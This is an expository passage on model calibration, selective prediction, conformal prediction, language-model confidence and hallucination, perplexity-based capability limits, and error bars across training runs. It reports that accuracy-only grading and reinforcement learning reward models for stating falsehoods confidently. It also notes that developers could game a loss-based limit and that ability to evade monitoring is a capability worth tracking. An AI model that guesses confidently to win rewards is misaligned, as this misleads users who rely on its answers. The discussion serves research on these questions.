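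The problem also arises under common, reasonable assumptions. Suppose a classifier diagnoses an illness whenever a blood marker is present. In the original data, half of the patients are ill, and the marker is present in 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. The classifier's accuracy is 80%. At a new clinic, the share of patients with the marker is 84% instead of 60%. There are two plausible explanations:

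- The illness is more common, but the marker is as frequent as before among ill and among healthy patients (label shift). Then 90% of the patients must be ill, because $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.3=0.84$. The accuracy is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.7=0.88$.
- The marker is more common, but the chance of illness is the same as before for patients with it and for patients without it (covariate shift). A positive diagnosis is then right 75% of the time and a negative one 87.5% of the time. The accuracy is $0.84\times0.75+0.16\times0.875=0.77$.

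The covariate shift and label shift cases have the same original data and the same unlabelled new data. If the classifier was calibrated on the original data, its average confidence at the new clinic is 0.77, which matches its accuracy there under covariate shift but is 11 points too low under label shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) says that methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume covariate shift.

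Knowing how often each class occurs in the new data would help in judging a model's confidence. If a model labels 70% of the images as cats and only 50% show cats, at least 20% of its answers are wrong, however confident it is. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (2023) called this mismatch between predicted and true class frequencies pseudo-label shift, and found that average confidence estimated accuracy less well as the shift grew. But in general, the shift can't be estimated without information about the true class frequencies.

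A small labelled sample avoids these assumptions. If the true accuracy is 80%, an estimate from 100 randomly chosen new cases is off by about 3.2 percentage points on average, close to the 3.09 that Li and colleagues achieved without labels. They recommend labelling a small sample when the shift may have changed the relation between confidence and correctness. Label-free estimates are most useful when even 100 labels are too expensive, or as a warning that labels are needed.

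### Answering only when confident

In selective prediction, a model answers only if its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstains, perhaps passing the case to a human expert. The share of cases it answers is called coverage, which is unrelated to the coverage of prediction intervals. The error rate among those cases is the selective risk.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to set the threshold. One is to set a maximum error rate and answer as many cases as possible within it, which suits a safety requirement. The other is to set a minimum share of cases to answer and make the error rate as low as possible, which suits an organisation whose experts can review only a certain number of cases.

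Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, present a method for setting the error rate in advance. They rank about 5,000 labelled cases by confidence and search for a threshold. At each step, they count the errors among cases above the threshold and compute an upper bound on the true error rate. The bound allows for chance and for the number of thresholds tried. For example, with a total failure probability of 0.1% split over 13 search steps, 1,000 cases above the threshold with no errors would give an upper bound of 0.94%.

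The table shows their results for a CIFAR-10 network, measured on cases that had played no part in choosing the threshold.

| Highest acceptable error rate | Share of cases answered | Error rate on answered cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None set | 100% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |

On ImageNet, the method answered almost 60% of cases and guaranteed, with 99.9% probability, that the right class would be among the network's top five guesses in at least 98% of those it answered. The guarantee assumes that future cases are drawn independently from the same source as the labelled ones.

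Selective prediction depends on how well confidence ranks the answers, so calibration alone is not enough. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real models with one that ranks perfectly, placing every right answer above every wrong one. Such a model with accuracy $a$ could answer a share $a$ of the cases without error, and its accuracy on any larger share $c$ would be $a/c$. The CIFAR-10 network answered 78.6% of cases at an error rate of 0.9%, but with a perfect ranking it could have answered about 94% at the same error rate.

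Part of this gap may be impossible to close. For example, ranking predictions of coin tosses perfectly would require knowing the outcomes in advance. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the rest to limits of the model, errors in the ranking, small samples, imperfect training and distribution shift.

Recalibration barely reduces the gap, because it hardly changes the order of the confidences. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Deep ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most, because averaging the networks' predictions changes which cases rank highest. In the other experiments, accuracy on the answered cases fell further below the perfect-ranking limit as the shift increased, so abstaining became less effective as users' need for it grew.

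Abstaining can reduce accuracy for some groups. Suppose a classifier is right on 60 of 100 people in a group, and its confidence exceeds the threshold on 20 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. If it abstains on the rest, its accuracy in this group falls from 60% to 40%, even if its overall accuracy rises.

Jones and colleagues found this pattern in a classifier of hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where gender was a misleading clue. As the model abstained more, average accuracy rose but accuracy in the worst group fell. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining helped every group, but unequally. Answering half of the cases instead of all raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst. Training the models to be about equally accurate across groups reduced the problem considerably, but this requires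 knowing the groups during training.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a single answer. It guarantees that the set contains the true outcome with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%, if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. Cases are exchangeable when every ordering of them is equally probable, as with independent draws from one source.

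For regression, a simple version works as follows:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. For each one, divide the size of the error by the stated spread to get a score.
3. For a target of $1-\alpha$, let $q$ be the score with rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, counting from the smallest and rounding the rank up.
4. For a new case with predicted mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, give the interval from $\mu-q\sigma$ to $\mu+q\sigma$.

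With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, $q$ is the 90th smallest score. If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, the new case's score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the chance that it is no larger than $q$ is at least 90%. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or its stated spread is wrong.

But the guarantee is an average over cases, and it does not apply to new data from a different source. For example, if errors are Gaussian, the two regression models that predicted the same spread on familiar data both have a $q$ of about 1.64 when calibrated on many familiar cases. In the unfamiliar region, the model whose spread widens to 1 gives intervals of ±1.64, which still cover 90% of outcomes. The model whose spread stays at 0.2 gives intervals of ±0.33, which cover only 26%.

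Adding unfamiliar cases to the calibration data restores the guarantee on overall coverage, but coverage in the unfamiliar region can still be low. If 5% of both the calibration cases and the new cases are unfamiliar, the narrow model's intervals widen to ±0.37. They then cover 93% of outcomes in the familiar region and 29% in the unfamiliar one, or about the guaranteed 90% overall.

Li and colleagues point out that conformal prediction also does not directly measure how well the underlying model performs. For a fair coin, a prediction set with both heads and tails always contains the outcome but doesn't help the user predict it.

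*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) uses the conformal approach to decide which machine-made labels to accept without human review. On ImageNet, 5.00% of the accepted labels were wrong when the target error rate was 5%, and 9.85% were wrong when it was 10%. The error rate changed fairly little when image brightness changed, but the method has no theoretical guarantee under such shifts.

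*Robust Validation* (2020) extends the guarantee to future data whose distribution lies within a chosen distance of the original one. A larger distance protects against more severe shifts but requires larger prediction sets. The paper describes its method for estimating a plausible distance as heuristic, so the user still has to judge how different the future data might be.

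## Likelihood and stated confidence in language models

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one, usually by a random draw from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each step has an NLL, like any other classification. But someone who asks a question cares about the whole answer, and the model does not output the probability that the answer is right.

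### Token probability, answer probability and verbal confidence

Token probability is the probability a language model assigns to each next piece of text. Answer probability is the chance that the model's reply is correct. Verbal confidence is the confidence stated in the reply, such as "I'm 90% sure".

Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of one exact wording, but the same answer can take many wordings. A model might have these probabilities:

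| Reply | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| "Sydney" | 0.30 |
| "Canberra" | 0.25 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.20 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.15 |
| All other replies | 0.10 |

The most probable wording is wrong, although the model gives answers that name Canberra a total probability of at least 0.60. Length causes a similar problem, because a correct explanation of 100 tokens has a probability of only about 0.006 even when each token has a probability of 0.95.

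A common remedy is to sample several replies and group them by meaning. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) compute the entropy over these groups, called semantic entropy, and treat high values as a warning that the model is making something up. Even two or three samples can reveal this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

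But the total over all wordings is still only the probability that the model will give a particular answer. If a misconception is common in the training text, a model can repeat it in every sample.

A model's verbal confidence is only indirectly tied to its token probabilities. The model generates the words "90% sure" as tokens that fit the preceding text, so the figure need not match the share of samples that agree or the share of answers that are right. One can still test its calibration by checking whether about 90% of the answers given with "90% sure" are right.

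### Perplexity and bits per byte

Perplexity is the exponential of the mean NLL per token. For a text of $M$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_M$,

$$\mathrm{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

If a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, the mean NLL is 1.15 and the perplexity is 3.2. This perplexity is equivalent to choosing evenly among 3.2 tokens at each step. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, for a model that gives every token in the text a probability of 1.

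Per-token NLL and perplexity depend on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, because both are calculated by dividing the total NLL by the number of tokens. Suppose two models give a text of 1,000 bytes the same total probability, with an NLL of 600. The first model's tokeniser cuts the text into 200 tokens and the second's cuts it into 250. The first model then has an NLL of 3.0 per token and a perplexity of 20.1, while the second has an NLL of 2.4 per token and a perplexity of 11.0, although they predict the text equally well.

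Dividing by the number of bytes removes this difference:

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{\text{total NLL}}{\text{number of bytes}\times\ln 2}.$$

Both models score 0.87. A small discrepancy remains because most tokenisers could split the same text in several ways, and the usual calculation counts only one. For a fair comparison, the models must also predict the same text. Program code is more repetitive than a novel, so its bits per byte are usually lower, and text that was in a model's training data gives a misleadingly low score.

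### Calibration before and after later training

Pretraining, the first stage of training, minimises the NLL of each next token over a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason why this should produce a kind of calibration. Let $A$ be the set of responses to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. Let $p(A)$ be the share of real text that falls in this set and $\hat p(A)$ the total probability the model assigns to it. Now multiply the model's probabilities in $A$ by a factor $s$ and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. This changes the expected NLL by

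$$\ln\big(1-\hat p(A)+s\,\hat p(A)\big)-p(A)\ln s,$$

and the derivative at $s=1$ is $\hat p(A)-p(A)$. If the two differ, a small change in $s$ lowers the loss, so training has not finished. For example, a model that gives the set 0.9 when its true share is 0.7 could lower its expected NLL by 0.15 this way. The argument covers only one threshold, and what it makes calibrated is the model's prediction of text, whether or not the text is true.

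The calibration of a model's answers is easiest to check on multiple-choice questions, because each answer is a single letter and can't be worded in different ways. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large pretrained models were well calibrated on such questions when the options appeared in a suitable format. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration worse. For open questions, they showed the model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true, and used the probability of the token for "true" as the probability that the answer was correct. This method worked better when the model also saw several of its other attempts.

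Later training can worsen calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the model's expected calibration error on part of a large multiple-choice exam rose from 0.007 before this training to 0.074 after it. Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same effect in models trained on human preferences, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it. In those models, at least, training had made the probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them.

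The likely reason is the reward in reinforcement learning, which is usually part of later training. The model produces answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. Suppose a model's evidence supports answer X with probability 0.6 and answer Y with probability 0.4, and a correct answer earns 1 point. If the model gives X 60% of the time and Y 40%, its expected reward is 0.52. If it always gives X, its expected reward is 0.60. Training therefore pushes the probability of X towards 1, though X is still right only 60% of the time. This reward is the improper score from the section on negative log likelihood, which equals 1 minus the probability of what happened, with its sign reversed. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model, which slows this change.

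Human raters also introduce bias. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so they can rate a plausible fabrication above an answer that admits ignorance.

The loss of calibration is not inevitable, because a developer can change the reward. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ with its answer and subtract a Brier penalty from the reward for being right. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

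$$p-\big[p(1-p)+(q-p)^2\big]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Training with this reward reportedly gives much better calibration than training with the ordinary reward, with no loss of accuracy.

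### Overconfidence on hard factual questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) consists of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Each model had to give an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The paper's calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more than they do in the expected calibration error (ECE).

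| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | 73% |
| o3-mini, high setting (text questions only) | 13.4% | 80% |

The model o3-mini was more accurate than DeepSeek-R1 but less well calibrated. Its stated confidence was further from its success rate.

On this exam, users would have done better to go by either model's accuracy than by its stated confidence. The square of this calibration error is the reliability term of the Brier score, which is 0.64 for o3-mini. Resolution cannot exceed the uncertainty term, which is $0.134\times0.866=0.12$, so even a perfect ranking of right and wrong answers could not have made up for the miscalibration. The same is true of DeepSeek-R1, whose reliability term is 0.53 and uncertainty term is 0.08.

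However, the exam exaggerates the problem because its makers kept questions that leading models of the time had answered wrongly. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 80% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. On the 200 it missed, it would have an accuracy of 0% and a calibration error of 80%. Models that weren't used to filter the questions are affected less, but they tend to fail on similar questions.

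Calibration error on the same exam can also fall just because accuracy rises, even if models are no better at estimating their own accuracy. A model that always states 95% confidence has a calibration error of about 82 points when it is right 13% of the time and 45 points when it is right half of the time.

SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions that models can decline to answer. In 2025 OpenAI published results for two of its smaller models. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 22% of the questions, wrong on 26% and declined the other 52%. The older o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and declined 1%. Its accuracy was two points higher, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. When it answered, it was right about 24% of the time, against 46% for GPT-5-thinking-mini.

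*AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, scores models on 6,000 questions by subtracting the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones, with no points added or subtracted for declining. Only three of the models tested scored above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question.

All of these results are for models from 2024 and 2025, and far more capable models have since replaced them. The results show that an accurate model can still be poor at judging its own accuracy, but they are a poor guide to how overconfident a model from late 2026 is.

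### Why grading only for accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues offer a two-part explanation of why models hallucinate, meaning that they state falsehoods confidently. The first part covers pretraining, and the second covers everything after it.

In pretraining, some errors follow from learning the distribution of text. Consider an even mix of true statements and random false ones, and use the model to sort them by calling a statement true if its probability exceeds a threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

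$$\text{error rate}\ge 2\times(\text{misclassification rate})-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta.$$

The error rate is how often the model generates something false. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false responses to a question, and $\delta=|\hat p(A)-p(A)|$ is the calibration gap from above. A question about someone's birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones. If the model misclassifies 40% of the statements and $\delta$ is 0.05, it generates a false date at least 74% of the time.

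Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn only the ones in its training data. A related result uses the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data to estimate how many are missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model with no information about someone's birthday can still be perfectly calibrated if it assigns each date a probability of 1/365. But sampling from this distribution produces a single date, which is wrong 364 times in 365, and the reader doesn't see its low probability.

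Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined were graded this way. The exception, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

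Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. With a probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected score of

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p>t$. For $t=0.5$ the penalty is 1, for 0.75 it is 3 (the paper misprints it as 2) and for 0.9 it is 9. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 points from guessing under ordinary grading and 0.2 under a target of 0.5. At a target of 0.75 it expects to lose 0.6, so it should abstain.

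Applied to the SimpleQA results, per 100 questions, the rule gives these scores:

| Model | No penalty | $t=0.5$ | $t=0.75$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even a mild penalty reverses the order of the two models. The negative scores are somewhat unfair to both, because neither was given a penalty in its instructions. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the instructions to include the target, so that a model can adapt to it and one model can be best at every target. They call this ability behavioural calibration. A tester can check it by varying $t$ and measuring how the shares of right and wrong answers change, without asking for a probability or grouping different wordings of the same answer.

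Multiplying the rule by $1-t$ turns it into the choice between acting and not acting at one threshold, whereas the Brier score and NLL cover all thresholds. A test at a single target checks only whether the model is on the right side of that target. A model that answers when it is at least 51% sure and one that answers only when it is at least 90% sure can both be following a target of 0.5 if their confidence never falls between those two levels on any question.

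One objection is that grading is only part of the cause of hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents two other accounts alongside that of Kalai and colleagues. In the first, hallucination comes from training on human preferences, since raters tend to like answers that agree with them, and new benchmark rules would not change this tendency. The second is a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know". The two claims are compatible because the proof treats abstaining as a failure to give the true answer, while Kalai and colleagues count it as valid.

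The grades "right", "wrong" and "don't know" are also crude. They don't measure how serious an error is, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is wrong throughout. They also leave no room for hedging, for asking what the user meant, or for giving the season of a birthday instead of the day. Kalai and colleagues admit this and defend the rule as a practical improvement over using only two grades. Ideally the penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, but that varies between users.

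It is also uncertain how well the remedy would carry over from tests to ordinary use. A model could learn to follow a target stated in the question but still guess when users don't state one, which they almost never do. The argument also shows what accuracy-only tests reward, but does not prove that these tests are the main cause of hallucination in any actual model. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer half of the questions, although declining could not improve its accuracy score. This suggests that developers can resist the incentive, but doing so lowered the model's accuracy ranking.

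### Perplexity as a yardstick of capability

In late 2026 the mean NLL of language models became a subject of AI policy. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and as a basis for shared safety standards. His argument starts from the equivalence between prediction and compression, expressed as bits per outcome in the section on negative log likelihood. He sees training a better compressor as the main source of new abilities, and thinks most other techniques make use of what the compressor has learned.

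He proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their methods for understanding and monitoring AI had reached a specified milestone. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on November 30 OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits of this kind, with safeguards before each step up.

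OpenAI also published scores for 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. The scores are log-perplexities, another name for the mean NLL per token. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, the perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

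In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and about five months at the later one.

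#### Objections to the measurement

The scores are per token, so the tokeniser matters. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If a tokeniser cut the same code into 10% more tokens, a log-perplexity of 0.76 would become 0.69 with no change in how well the model predicts. That alone would put the score in the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. Measuring bits per byte would solve this, but each company would have to run the same test on text that none of them had trained on.

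The same problem may affect OpenAI's own curve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions a concern that the scores do not correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokeniser needs fewer tokens for the same code, it would raise the score per token, hiding some of the progress between 2023 and 2025 and making the later acceleration look sharper. OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out dataset was small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which the blog's author doubts but does not rule out.

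#### Kaplan's reply

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The most basic problem with a limit on loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the relevant figures. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. NLL and error can disagree in the same way. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*,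 notes that o3's loss was also roughly the same as GPT-4o's, so its 22-point lead came from something other than better text prediction, much of it from reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's scores support Kaplan here. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4 was almost three years earlier, so nearly all of the company's progress in between came from later training and from models that reason before they answer. Perplexity does not measure the benefit of this reasoning because it is calculated token by token on a given text.

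The second drawback Kaplan raises is that developers could game the measure. At almost no cost, they could change training to make the loss look worse while the model stays as capable. NLL is a proper scoring rule, but that only discourages gaming by forecasters who want a good score. A limit that restricts the best predictors gives developers a reason to want a bad score, which they could get simply by making the model's probabilities less extreme.

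He also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce behaviour developers did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore track three things besides loss: capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

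Pachocki had proposed perplexity together with other measurements, so the dispute is only about how much a limit on perplexity would achieve. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated this from reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining perplexity, scores on a capability index rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of open weight reasoning models, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text.

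If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov is unsure of, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. A cap would also move money and researchers into later training, which could make progress there faster than it was in his data.

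## What a standard error over runs measures

A model's NMSE, NLL and calibration error all depend partly on chance, and they change when a researcher retrains the model with a new random seed or tests it on new cases. Papers usually report an average over several runs with an error bar, such as 0.45 ± 0.02. The error bar reflects only what the researcher changed between runs, so two error bars of the same size can measure different sources of variation.

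### What can change between runs

A new run of the same experiment can differ from the last one in several ways:

- The initial weights. Training starts from random numbers, and different starts lead to different networks.
- The order of the training data. Networks usually learn from small batches, so a new shuffle changes every update.
- The data split. A new split changes both the cases the model learns from and the cases that test it.
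- The hyperparameter search. Settings such as the learning rate often come from a search with its own randomness and its own validation data.
- Sampling at test time. Monte Carlo dropout averages over random passes through the network, and a language model usually draws its answers at random.

If a researcher trains five networks on one fixed split and changes only the initial weights, the error bar shows how much the initial weights affect the results on that split. Another split could raise the error by a third, and the five results would not show it.

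A single seed often controls several sources of randomness at once. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained language models to reason in Greek. They ran one configuration three times and changed only the seed, which set the initial values of the added weights and the order of the data. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. In the run that scored 68.7, 41% of the answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two.

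This range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or training method they had found by comparing single runs, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. Other measurements varied little across the same three networks. In all three runs the typical reasoning was entirely in Greek, and its typical length was between 132 and 152 words. The noise in one score is therefore a poor guide to the noise in another.

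### Standard deviation and standard error

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the scores of $n$ independent runs and $\bar x$ their average. The standard deviation over runs and the standard error are

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

The standard deviation measures how far a single run typically lies from the average. The standard error measures how far that average typically lies from the average over infinitely many runs. With more runs, the standard deviation settles near a fixed value, while the standard error shrinks towards zero.

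Suppose five runs have NLLs of 0.42, 0.47, 0.39, 0.51 and 0.46. The average is 0.45, the standard deviation 0.046 and the standard error 0.021. The standard error shows how precisely these runs estimate the training method's average NLL, but someone who will train one network and rely on it needs the standard deviation, because their network could easily score 0.40 or 0.50.

Some software, such as NumPy, divides by $n$ instead of $n-1$ by default. With three runs, this makes the standard deviation 18% smaller.

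An unlabeled plus-or-minus value can be either a standard deviation or a standard error, and the choice can change the conclusion. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), which introduced deep ensembles, doesn't label these values in its main regression table. For yacht hull resistance, the table gives a root mean squared error of 1.11 ± 0.38 for dropout and 1.58 ± 0.48 for the ensemble, each averaged over 20 splits. If the error bars are standard errors and the two averages are independent, the difference of 0.47 has a standard error of 0.61, so it could easily be chance. If they are standard deviations, they must be divided by $\sqrt{20}$, about 4.5, to get standard errors. The difference is then 3.4 times its standard error of 0.14, which is fairly strong evidence that dropout had the lower error.

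The error bars are almost certainly standard deviations. Gal and Ghahramani, whose dropout results the table reproduces, later corrected the figure of 0.38 to a standard error of 0.09.

### Intervals from a few runs

A 95% interval for the long-run average is

$$\bar x\pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $t_{n-1}$ comes from Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. With many runs the multiplier approaches the familiar 1.96. With few runs it is larger, because the standard deviation is itself a rough estimate.

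| Runs | Multiplier | Half-width of the interval, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 12.71 | 8.98 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47 |

For the five NLLs above, the interval is 0.45 ± 2.78 × 0.021, or 0.39 to 0.51. With five runs, a multiplier of 1.96 gives an interval that contains the long-run average only 88% of the time. An error bar of one standard error contains it 63% of the time with five runs and 58% with three.

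The formula assumes that the runs are independent and their scores roughly Gaussian, and a run that collapses violates the second assumption. Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026), in *Projected Distillation*, trained language models on lightly corrected versions of their own wrong answers. Three networks that differed only in their training seed scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on a set of mathematics problems. The average is 0.583 and the standard error 0.137, so the t interval runs from −0.01 to 1.17, which includes every possible accuracy from 0 to 1. The three individual scores are more informative because they show that two runs went well and one went badly.

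Three runs also give a very imprecise estimate of the size of the noise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points from their three seeds, but the 95% confidence interval for the true value is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

### The standard error over test cases

Even a single trained model has a standard error, because its score depends on which cases happened to be in the test set. If case $i$ has the loss $\ell_i=-\ln p_i(y_i)$ and the NLL is the average of $N$ such losses, then

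$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{test}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\ell_i-\mathrm{NLL})^2}.$$

Deshpande and colleagues use this formula and take two standard errors on either side as an approximate 95% interval. This approach requires independent test cases and losses with finite variance.

When a Gaussian model predicts the right mean and spread, its losses have a standard deviation of 0.71, so 1,000 test cases give a standard error of 0.02. For the overconfident model from the earlier examples, whose predicted spread was a quarter of its true error, the losses have a standard deviation of 11.3 and the standard error is 0.36. Its NLL of 5.92 is therefore much less precise than the −0.19 of the model with the right spread, although both come from the same test set.

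A single extreme case can dominate both the mean NLL and its standard error. In an earlier example, one error of forty standard deviations raised the mean NLL of 1,000 cases by 0.8. It also raises the standard error from 0.02 to 0.80. But if the test set contains no such case, the standard error stays small even though one could still occur.

The standard error over test cases treats the trained model as fixed, so it leaves out the variation between training runs. A larger test set reduces this standard error but doesn't affect the variation between runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the error from sampling 1,000 questions at ±3.4 points and judged the variation between their training runs to be about twice as large. An error bar over questions from a single run would then cover only the smaller source of error.

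#### Questions that share a source

The formula also fails when test cases are not independent. Reading tests, for example, often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. In 2024 Evan Miller recommended clustered standard errors for such tests of language models. The calculation adds up the deviations within each cluster $c$ before squaring them:

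$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac1N\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\Big)^2},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average over all questions. If the questions in a cluster tend to go right or wrong together, their deviations have the same sign and add up instead of cancelling.

Suppose a test has 100 passages with ten questions each, and a model answers 80% of the questions correctly. Treating the 1,000 questions as independent gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. If results on the same passage have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large and the standard error is 2.4 points. With a correlation of 1, the standard error would be the same as for 100 independent questions.

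#### Small tests

In 2025 Bowyer and co-authors warned against using the normal approximation for error bars when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions, because the bars tend to be too narrow. In the extreme case where a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, every score equals the average, so the formula gives a standard error of 0 and an interval from 100% to 100%. An exact 95% interval, calculated from the binomial distribution, runs from 83% to 100%.

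Deshmukh and colleagues used one test with only 40 problems, so each problem is worth 2.5 percentage points. The untrained model's standard error was 3 points, and they advise against drawing conclusions from differences below about 6 points on this test.

### Separating training, test cases and evaluation noise

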